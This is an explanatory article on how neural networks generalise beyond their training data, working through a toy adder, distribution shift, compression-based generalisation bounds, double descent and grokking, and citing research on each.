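# Generalisation in neural networks, from narrow learned functions to general learning

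## What generalisation means in deep learning

Generalisation is a trained model's success on cases that were not in its training data. A spam filter, for example, is useful only if it correctly sorts messages sent after it was built. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and found little agreement on what good generalisation looks like or how to test for it. This is partly because the word covers several different achievements. A small network that adds two-digit numbers is enough to show the differences between them.

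### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. An input (for the adder, the pair 47 and 38) passes through layers of simple units, which produce an answer. Each unit, or "neuron", takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The multipliers in those sums are the network's weights, and changing them changes the function the network computes.

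Training chooses the weights. The engineer supplies examples, each an input with its right answer, and a loss, which is a formula for how wrong an output is. For addition, the engineer does not program in a rule for carrying the one. If the loss is the squared error and the network answers 80 for 47 + 38, the loss on that example is (80 − 85)² = 25. The training algorithm works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss on a batch of examples. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this step many thousands of times.

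Generalisation needs explaining because the loss measures error only on the training examples. A pair of numbers that is not among them does not affect the weights, so the network's answer for that pair is a by-product of fitting the others.

A large language model is a function of the same kind. Its input is a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. Developers train it in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the loss is high wherever it gave the actual next token a low probability. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of learning from a written target. Each attempt is scored,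 and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may reflect people's preferences or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, come from an automatic check, such as a program that confirms the answer to a sum.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the model's size, to prepare them for long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days on 1,024 graphics processors. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine days.

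A language model is trained in stages, so it has no single training distribution (the range of situations its training examples came from, and how often each occurs). A question may be ordinary in the pretraining text but quite unlike anything in the fine-tuning set. Hupkes and colleagues therefore ask, for every test, between which two stages the data differ. Outsiders often cannot tell, because developers of large models often keep the training data private.

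### The generalisation gap

Training error is the average loss on the examples the model trained on. What matters in use is the expected loss on a fresh draw from the same distribution. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, call these the empirical risk and the population risk, and define the generalisation gap as the shortfall between seen and unseen examples. For a model f and n training examples:

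R(f) = expected value of loss(f(X), Y), over new draws (X, Y)

Rₛ(f) = (1/n) × the sum of loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the training examples

generalisation gap = R(f) − Rₛ(f)

Engineers rarely know the distribution, so they cannot calculate R(f). Instead, they set some examples aside before training and use the error on this test set to estimate it.

There are 90 two-digit numbers, so there are 8,100 ordered pairs to add. Suppose an engineer draws 2,500 pairs at random, trains the adder on 2,000 and holds back 500 for testing. The trained adder gets 20 of the 2,000 training pairs wrong, a training error of 1%, and 45 of the 500 test pairs wrong, a test error of 9%. The estimated gap is 8 percentage points. With only 500 test pairs, another draw could easily have given a test error of 8% or 10%. If the engineer keeps adjusting the network until it does well on those 500 pairs, they have effectively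 become training data.

A small gap between training and test error does not prove that a model is good. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained network, whose error is about equally large on training and test data. An untrained network for addition would get nearly every pair wrong in both sets, so its gap would be close to zero. A table that stores only the 2,000 training sums has the largest possible gap, because it has no training error and fails on every withheld pair.

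Real failures are usually milder versions of these. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes a model as overfitting when it is so flexible that it fits the noise in a finite sample, and as underfitting when it fails to capture the structure of the data, either because it is too rigid or because training stopped too soon. Overfitting shows up as a wide gap, but an underfitted model can perform poorly even when the gap is narrow.

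### Four achievements under one name

The gap concerns *new cases from the same distribution*. If 61 + 27 is withheld, it differs from the training pairs only in that the random draw left it out. Most of the mathematics of generalisation is limited to this setting. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, note that when test data come from a different distribution, there are no guarantees in the general case.

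With *shifted inputs*, the inputs in use differ systematically from those in training, so they are out of distribution. Suppose nearly all the training pairs were below 50, and a shop then uses the adder for goods that mostly cost more than that. The right answer to each sum stays the same, and only the frequency of the sums changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The 2021 textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates it with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them.

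Sometimes the right answer changes too. 47 + 38 is 85 on a till but 25 on the minute hand of a clock, so a model that receives only the two numbers cannot be right in both places. This is concept shift, though Hupkes and colleagues call it label shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) reserves "label shift" for a change in how often each answer occurs, and the table follows that usage.

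| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | For the adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Frequency of inputs, p(x) | Right answer to each input, p(y given x) | Large numbers come up more often |
| Label | Frequency of answers, p(y) | Mix of inputs behind each answer, p(x given y) | Sums above 100 come up more often, from the usual pairs |
| Concept | Right answer to each input, p(y given x) | Frequency of inputs, p(x) | The same pairs now stand for minutes |
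| Full | Both p(x) and p(y given x) | Neither | Minutes, and mostly large numbers |

The term "out of distribution" covers every row, so it is a weak description. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the label does not by itself specify what changed. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* that there is no reason in advance to expect a model that copes with one shift to cope with another. A model that can add larger numbers than it was trained on may still fail when a customer types "forty-seven plus thirty-eight".

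*New combinations of known parts* pose a different difficulty. Suppose a network learns to add two numbers and, separately, to double a single number. If it is then asked for double the sum of 21 and 34, it has to add them to get 55 and double that to get 110. It has learned both steps but never combined them, and succeeding at this is called compositional generalisation.

Combinations vary in how new they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) grades this novelty using toy operations on strings of letters. One operation shifts each letter thirteen places through the alphabet, turning APPL into NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, turning NCCY into CCYN. The easiest test repeats the operations used in training. Harder tests combine trained operations in new ways or mix them with untrained ones, and the hardest uses only operations absent from training.

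A network may also face *wholly new tasks*. For example, nothing the adder has learned lets it determine which of two numbers has more divisors. It must learn a new rule, either through further training or, in the case of a language model, from instructions and examples in the prompt (in-context learning). *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats this as a distribution shift in tasks rather than samples. A new task may lie between the training tasks or outside the region they came from.

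These boundaries are less sharp than the names suggest. Suppose a model is given an unfamiliar operation, #, where 12 # 30 = 72 and 20 # 11 = 42. It would have to work out the rule, a + 2b, which is only doubling followed by adding. Whether the test measures recombination or something closer to learning afresh depends on which of these parts the training covered, so we cannot tell from the test questions alone.

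### Narrow functions and context

The trained adder is a narrow learned function. It gives right answers to a single kind of question over a limited range of inputs. Its training examples do not determine what it will do with 470 + 380, because countless functions agree on all 8,100 two-digit pairs but differ on other inputs. Ordinary addition fits those pairs, and so does a function that returns the correct sum up to 198 and zero for anything larger. Which function training finds depends on the network's inductive bias, which *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes as a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

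A network can also compute different things in different contexts if it takes a second input, a context c, and computes f(c, x). With c set to "till", the pair 47 and 38 yields 85, and with c set to "minutes" it yields 25, using the same weights. Ordinary language often requires this context-sensitive behaviour. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review.

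Adding the context to the input also changes the type of shift the model faces. A reviewer's phrase that has contradictory labels for two products is a case of concept shift. If the input names the product, the labels no longer conflict, and what remains is covariate shift, or no shift at all if training covered both products. A prompt likewise makes the task part of a language model's input, so one set of weights can hold many narrow functions, with the context selecting among them. A skill may or may not generalise across the inputs it handles, and it also may or may not generalise across the contexts in which the model applies it.

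### Breadth of skill and efficiency of learning

People who call a model "general" may mean that it does many things or that it learns new things quickly. A model could have either quality without much of the other.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that tests of skill don't measure the ability to generalise, because a developer can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge by hand or adding training data. In the adder example, a table of all 8,100 sums scores perfectly, and so does a programmer's short addition routine, yet neither has learned to do anything it was not given. Chollet's own example is a program that meets each new situation with the response stored for the most similar old one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game without getting any better at generalising.

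He therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account three other quantities: the system's priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (how much practice it gets), and how much the test situations differ from that practice. If two learners start with the same priors, and one reaches 99% accuracy at addition after 40 examples while the other needs 4,000, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition. In the formal version, a network together with its training algorithm is the "intelligent system", and the trained network with its weights frozen is only a "skill program". A language model that adapts to a new task inside its prompt doesn't fit this division well, because it acquires some skill while its weights are frozen.

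Chollet also ranked generalisation by degree. Local generalisation means handling new points from a known distribution, as the adder does with its withheld pairs. Broad generalisation means handling a wide family of related tasks, including situations the designers could not foresee, such as a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Even extreme generalisation is relative to some scope. Human intelligence is general only within the range of human concerns, and people who pack shapes well in two dimensions do very badly in four.

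Chollet offered the definition as a useful one and did not claim it was the only valid one. Two papers raise reasonable reservations about it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence as a whole reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition of artificial general intelligence based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's may be so narrow that it covers only aptitude for one class of puzzle, the ARC-AGI tests that put it into practice. The concern about narrowness applies more to the choice of test than to the idea of efficiency, which a tester could measure on other tasks.

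General learning, the ability to acquire a wide range of new skills about as efficiently as a person can, requires both breadth and efficiency. Breadth alone does not establish it, since a developer can add skills one data set at a time. Efficiency is hard to measure because someone has to decide what counts as experience. A language model that picks up addition from five examples in a prompt seems to learn quickly only if the sums in its pretraining text are ignored.

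## Why networks that could memorise still predict new cases

Large networks often have enough weights to store every training example, as the table of 2,000 sums does. Unlike the table, they often predict new cases well, which classical learning theory gives little reason to expect.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues measured how much networks can store. They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They then trained standard image networks on the relabelled images, including one with about 1.65 million weights. They also tried a larger network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories.

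| Data set | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so test accuracy fell to chance. Training accuracy hardly fell, and training took only a little longer. When the team randomised only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share they had changed. The networks were learning the remaining pattern while also memorising the exceptions.

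The experiment shows that a network can generalise well even when it has enough weights to store its training data. A theorem in the same paper shows how few weights this storage requires. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples that consist of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 images, which the team cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of what their network had. A model with few parameters can also have a large capacity to fit labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter but unlimited capacity.

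Capacity is a more careful measure than a parameter count. It describes how flexibly the set of functions a network can express fits arbitrary labels. One version, Rademacher complexity, is the average match that the best function in the set achieves with random labels of +1 and −1. True error is guaranteed to be at most the training error plus twice this complexity, plus a small term. If a network can fit any random labelling, its complexity is 1, and the bound guarantees only an error rate below about 200%. Statisticians call this bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

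Refining the measure of capacity doesn't explain why the gap differed between the two CIFAR-10 runs, because both used the same network, images and training algorithm. An explanation based only on these must predict the same gap for both runs. Regularisation, meaning weight penalties and other devices that discourage complicated solutions, doesn't provide the missing explanation either, because every figure in the table comes from training without it. Adding it raised accuracy by less than four points on CIFAR-10, although it raised accuracy by 18 points on ImageNet.

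All of this is consistent with the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a learner needs low capacity to have a guarantee that holds for every data distribution. A network with high capacity may still do well on particular kinds of data, but the classical theorems cannot guarantee that it will.

### A bound from short descriptions

Wilson argues that an older, less well-known kind of bound gives the right answer for both runs. It depends on the function that training found, not on the others the network could have computed. The proof takes four steps. Each answer counts as right or wrong, so the population risk R(h) and the empirical risk Rₛ(h) of a function h are error rates.

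1. Fix one function h before looking at the data. Its training error then behaves like the share of heads in n coin tosses and rarely strays far from the true rate. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that R(h) exceeds Rₛ(h) by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²).
2. Training chooses h after seeing the data, so it may choose a function that did well by luck. The bound therefore has to hold for all candidate functions at once. Give each function a weight P(h) in advance, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. If δ is the overall risk of error we accept, allot h the share P(h)δ.
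3. Set exp(−2nt²) equal to P(h)δ and solve for t.
4. Add up the shares. The chance that even one function exceeds its limit is at most δ.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

R(h) ≤ Rₛ(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The bound holds for any choice of P, but a poor choice makes it useless. Wilson sets P(h) to about 2 to the power −K, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes h. Nobody can calculate K in general, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces the trained network gives an upper limit on it, so an engineer can evaluate the bound by compressing the network. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the argument from single functions to probability distributions over functions.

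Suppose a network trains on 10 million examples with yes/no labels, and we accept a 5% risk that the bound fails. If the trained network compresses to 1 million bits, ln(1/P(h)) is about 693,000 and ln(1/δ) is only about 3. Dividing their sum by 20 million, twice the number of examples, and taking the square root gives a penalty of about 0.19. With a training error of 2%, the true error is at most about 21%.

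If the labels are random, a list of 10 million yes/no labels almost never has a description much shorter than 10 million bits, so neither does a network that reproduces them all. The penalty is then about 0.59, so even with no training error, the bound allows an error rate of about 59%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The formula distinguishes the two cases, which capacity could not do.

The bounds can also be informative for real networks. Wilson cites a bound showing, with 95% confidence, that a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

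Researchers disagree about how much this explains. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the theorem but point out that the bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen P, which is an assumption about the data that the theorem doesn't supply. They also object that the length of a description depends on the language, so no function is simple in itself. Wilson replies that a compiler can translate one programming language into another and usually takes only kilobytes. This is convincing for large data sets. A compiler of 5 kilobytes, or 40,000 bits, would barely change the penalty of 0.19, though it would make any bound for the adder's 2,000 sums useless. The objection about data is harder to answer. Wilson cites evidence that both real-world data and the functions that networks favour tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that is an empirical finding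 and not part of the proof.

### Soft inductive bias, benign overfitting and double descent

A network that can represent almost any function will learn a compressible one only if something biases it towards one. Wilson calls such an inductive bias soft if it rules out no solutions. His main example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on each term that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, countless settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, but the line has the lowest penalty. If the data follow a curve, the model uses higher powers as needed. Wilson compared a quadratic, an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial and a penalised one on three problems of differing complexity. The penalised version matched or beat the other two at every size of training set.

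A 150th-order polynomial of the same kind reproduces the random-label puzzle, since it gives a sensible curve for structured data but can also pass through every point of pure noise. Researchers call it *benign overfitting* when a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well. For example, a model could learn a smooth function with a very narrow spike at each mislabelled example. New cases seldom land on a spike, so the spikes do little harm. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe work on linear regression that splits the learned function into a simple part, which makes the predictions, and a spiky part, which fits the noise. In practice, fitting the noise often does a little harm, leaving test error somewhat above the best achievable level.

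In *double descent*, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. The peak comes near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. Very few solutions fit the data at that point, and fitting the noise distorts the learned function. With more parameters, many solutions fit, so training can favour some over others.

A linear model with one training example shows one form this preference can take. The example has two inputs, both equal to 1, and a target of 10, so any two weights that add up to 10 will fit it, such as (10, 0), (14, −4) or (5, 5). Starting from zero, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that reduces the loss) arrives at (5, 5). This pair has the smallest sum of squares, at 50, compared with 100 for (10, 0) and 212 for (14, −4). With ten such inputs, every weight would be 1 and the sum of squares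 only 10, so the larger model has a solution with smaller weights.

For neural networks, Wilson uses effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which a small change to the weights noticeably raises the loss. As he widened an image network, this number rose until the network could fit its training data, then fell along with the test loss. He also notes that physicists described double descent as early as 1989, and that it occurs in linear models, so it isn't unique to deep learning.

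However, small weights are not a general measure of simplicity. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model of this kind to images of handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390.

### Optimiser or architecture

Researchers disagree about what biases networks towards simple functions. One possible source is the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. In the linear example, gradient descent reached (5, 5) because it started at zero and moved only in the direction determined by the data. The other possible source is the architecture, the arrangement of units and layers. If most weight settings that fit the data also generalise, almost any search method will find a good one. Wilson leans towards the architecture, citing experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until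 the training loss was low. The resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a version of this for networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. Their hypothetical learner picks at random from all the weight settings within a fixed range that fit the training data. Suppose the network has W units in each of D layers, and a much smaller network, with w units in each of d layers, could explain the data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner's error rate is at most about wdWD/n, where n is the number of training examples. The large network has about W²D weights, so for W = 1,000, w = 10 and d = 3, this bound is about 33 times smaller than the number of weights divided by n.

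The proof compares volumes of weight settings. If the small network is placed inside the large one and the extra units are kept at zero, the weights on connections out of those units multiply zero and can take any value. A single small network therefore corresponds to an enormous volume of weight settings for the large one, all computing nearly the same function. Functions that generalise badly rarely fit the data. One that is wrong in 10% of cases has a chance of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, of getting 1,000 examples right.

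Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic. Their theorem shows that an architecture can be enough for generalisation, but not what happens in real training. Their result for noisy labels is also weak for wide networks, because the upper bound on the error grows with the width times the share of wrong labels.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, studied real training and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 many times, varying the scale of its random starting weights. With plain gradient descent in small steps, the network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this spread almost unchanged. With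 Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the spread was only 4.3 points. A standard recipe, with larger steps, altered copies of the images and a steady pull of the weights towards zero, removed the spread and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

A network with two weights, a and b, that computes abx shows how the starting weights can affect the final ones. Gradient descent in extremely small steps leaves a² − b² unchanged, so the final weights always depend on the starting ones. Larger steps and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, both break this dependence.

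Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity preference that matters in practice comes from the training recipe. Their results show that fitting the training data is not enough to generalise well, since the networks that scored 58.6% fitted it too. But this doesn't contradict Madhow and Wang, because gradient descent from a large starting point is very different from picking a solution at random and can end at an untypical one. Even the worst networks scored nearly six times better than chance. The evidence comes from one family of networks on one small data set, which is too little to support even a best guess, but it fits the view that architecture and data largely explain why networks generalise at all, while the training recipe determines how well they do so.

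### Guarantees for reinforcement learning

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extended compression bounds to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. It covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries, with 439,000 to 2.5 million training questions in each area.

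The researchers described only the change from the base model, because describing all 4 billion weights would have made the bound vacuous. They trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, then trained a "student" with far fewer adjustable numbers to imitate it, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five levels. The student's changes compressed to about 15,000 times less space than the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. A language model samples its answers, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. The researchers therefore treated the random numbers used in sampling as an extra input, and scored 64 answers per question.

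With 95% confidence, the student's accuracy on new questions exceeds the base model's by at least 9–51%, depending on the domain, so the gains can't come only from memorised answers to the training questions. These lower bounds are within 6–11% of the accuracy the team measured. The guarantee applies to the compressed student but not to the teacher. It also requires P, which here includes the base model, to be independent of the training questions. This is hard to confirm for problems from public collections, since they may have been in the base model's pretraining data.

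All these bounds assume that the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new cases. Zhu and colleagues note that theirs fail when the domain changes, unless someone has labelled examples from the new domain. With such examples, the compression term drops out of the formula, leaving the same guarantee that any ordinary test set provides. Simplicity also does not determine whether a function will be correct outside the training distribution, since a shortcut may have a shorter description than the rule the engineer wanted. The adder's rival function, which returns zero for sums above 198, takes only slightly longer to describe than addition. The bound gives both functions nearly the same guarantee for new two-digit pairs, but no guarantee for 470 + 380.

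## How a network moves from stored answers to a procedure

A network can fit a table of sums by storing each answer or by learning a procedure that works for every sum. Some small networks do both in a single training run, first memorising the training examples and only much later starting to answer unseen cases correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. It is useful to study because these networks are small enough for researchers to examine their inner workings and see what changed.

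### The original experiment

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, much as a minute hand shows only the remainder after dividing by 60. For division, the network trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11.

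Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to catch up.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. The network failed to generalise on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

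### A procedure for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network computes. It was a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that had trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The network treats numbers as angles on a circle, so adding two numbers becomes adding two angles:

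1. It converts the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so counting up by 113 leads back to the same point on the circle.
2. It combines these using a school identity, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it uses the same kind of identity to get cos(w(a + b − c)). It adds up these terms for several values of k, and the highest total wins.

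A cosine is never more than 1, and each of these terms reaches 1 only when a + b and c leave the same remainder. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2, the terms are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
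| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

All three waves peak at 2 and cancel out elsewhere. With k = 1 alone, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 would score 0.62. Modulo 113, the network used five waves. With only one, the runner-up would score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin.

The team checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five waves raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five waves lowered it by 70%.

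Deleting the five waves also showed what happened during the delay, because if the deletion hurts performance on the training examples, the network must already be relying on the procedure. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually relied more on the waves, although test loss stayed flat. Test loss collapsed and accuracy jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded.

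*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how different training settings lead networks to learn different circuits for the same sums. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Modular multiplication long seemed to have no neat circuit, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the network turns it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Since 5 = 3⁵ and 4 = 3⁴, their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which leaves the remainder 6. Earlier analysts had missed the pattern because they looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order instead of ordering them by exponent.

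### Why the general circuit wins

If the network already fits its training data, something else must favour the procedure. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it is weight decay. With weight decay, training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answers, which takes larger weights. The second term makes larger weights costly. A circuit that gives equally confident answers with smaller weights is more efficient, so training can lower the total by strengthening it and weakening its rival.

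Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of training examples. Suppose the general procedure needs squared weights totalling 60 however many examples there are, while storing answers needs 0.1 per example. Storage is then more efficient with 300 examples, where it needs 30, but less efficient with 2,000, where it needs 200. The two are equally efficient at the critical size of 600 examples. For generalisation to be delayed, the general circuit must also be slower to learn, since otherwise the network would generalise from the start.

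Varma and colleagues used this account to predict that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. They trained networks on the whole addition table until they answered perfectly, then continued on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, even though every remaining example was consistent with the procedure. The threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. They also predicted that a network might reach only partial test accuracy if its circuits for memorising and for the procedure were evenly matched, and this happened in at least 6 of 200 runs near the threshold.

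These predictions are good evidence for the theory, but the theory is incomplete. The million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself tends towards small weights, as in the linear example of the previous section, but they did not test this.

### How long the delay lasts, and when there is one

If shrinking weights drive the change, the delay should depend on how fast they shrink. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula that holds up to a constant factor:

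delay ≈ (1/ηλ) × ln(V₁/V₂)

Here η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), λ is the strength of weight decay, and V₁ and V₂ are the sums of squared weights after the network memorises and after it generalises. If ηλ is 0.001, weight decay alone shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, so a tenfold fall in the sum of squares takes about 1,150 steps, or twice as many if λ is halved.

The pattern held across 293 runs, though forecasts made at the moment of memorisation were off by 35% on average. On one task the sum of squares grew instead of shrinking, and all 15 runs generalised without delay, as the theory requires. But the formula gives an infinite delay without weight decay, so it can't explain the million-step run either.

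Model size also matters, but a network big enough to memorise its training set does not always grok. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight. Half of the division table modulo 113 contains about 43,000 bits of answers, so about 55,000 weights should be enough to store them. Networks with ample room for their tables often generalised immediately, without the delay seen in grokking.

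The outcome depended on which solution the network reached first. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, a network took roughly 3,100 passes to memorise random labels that would fill half of its capacity, but only 37 to memorise labels that would fill a tenth. Larger networks therefore memorise a given table much faster. Grokking began at roughly the network size where memorising became faster than generalising. Extrapolating from smaller tables, Song and Ye predicted that no size of network would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. At moduli of 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay between memorising and generalising in all ten runs.

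Small numerical differences can also decide whether an individual run succeeds. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a network of 11,856 weights hundreds of times, counting a run as successful if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen cases. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters rounding errors by changing the order of additions, flipped the outcome in 49 of 300 runs, though the overall success rate did not measurably change. A single run is therefore weak evidence about what a network can learn. Failure on sparse data is also weak evidence, because the network never learned (a × b + c × d) modulo 10 from about 8% of the possible inputs but succeeded in all five runs with 40%.

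The delay in grokking does not itself make the final network better. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) rescaled the weights so that the same network either grokked or learned steadily, and most runs ended within a few percent of each other in accuracy.

### Limited transfer to new facts

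A network that has learned a procedure should be able to apply it to new material. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that chain two facts. For example, someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can say when Barack's wife was born. The networks learned 40,000 invented facts of this kind, but their training included chained questions about only 95% of them.

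After about a million steps, a network could also answer chained questions about the other 5%. Its middle layers represented the linking entity (Michelle, in the example) before later layers produced the answer. A second network, which saw more chained questions in training, developed the same internal process within 300,000 steps. In this experiment, long training made up for sparse data but did not add a new ability.

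The team then taught the networks 2,000 new facts. If the new fact came first in the chain, the network could use it immediately. If it came second, the network found the linking entity but not the answer, so the circuit was only partly general. Another network showed the late jump in accuracy typical of grokking without ever representing the linking entity, and it couldn't chain new facts with old ones at all. A grokking curve therefore does not prove that a network has learned the intended procedure. These results apply to transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer, and He and colleagues warn that they may not extend to standard transformers.

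### Arithmetic inside language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of predicting text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside four of them, including two Llama 3 models, and found neither a stored table of answers nor a single algorithm. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers accounted for most of the computation for each operation. They matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, such as "the result is between 150 and 180" or "the first number is even".

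A combination of such rules can identify an exact answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another results from 140 to 160, and a third results ending in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three. Disabling every neuron of one type cut accuracy on the relevant problems from 95% by an average of 29 points. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. The model fails when the combined support for the right answer is too weak.

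In the one model whose training history the team could examine, the rules in this "bag of heuristics" accumulated gradually rather than replacing an earlier mechanism. They accounted for most of the model's arithmetic from the earliest stage the team studied.

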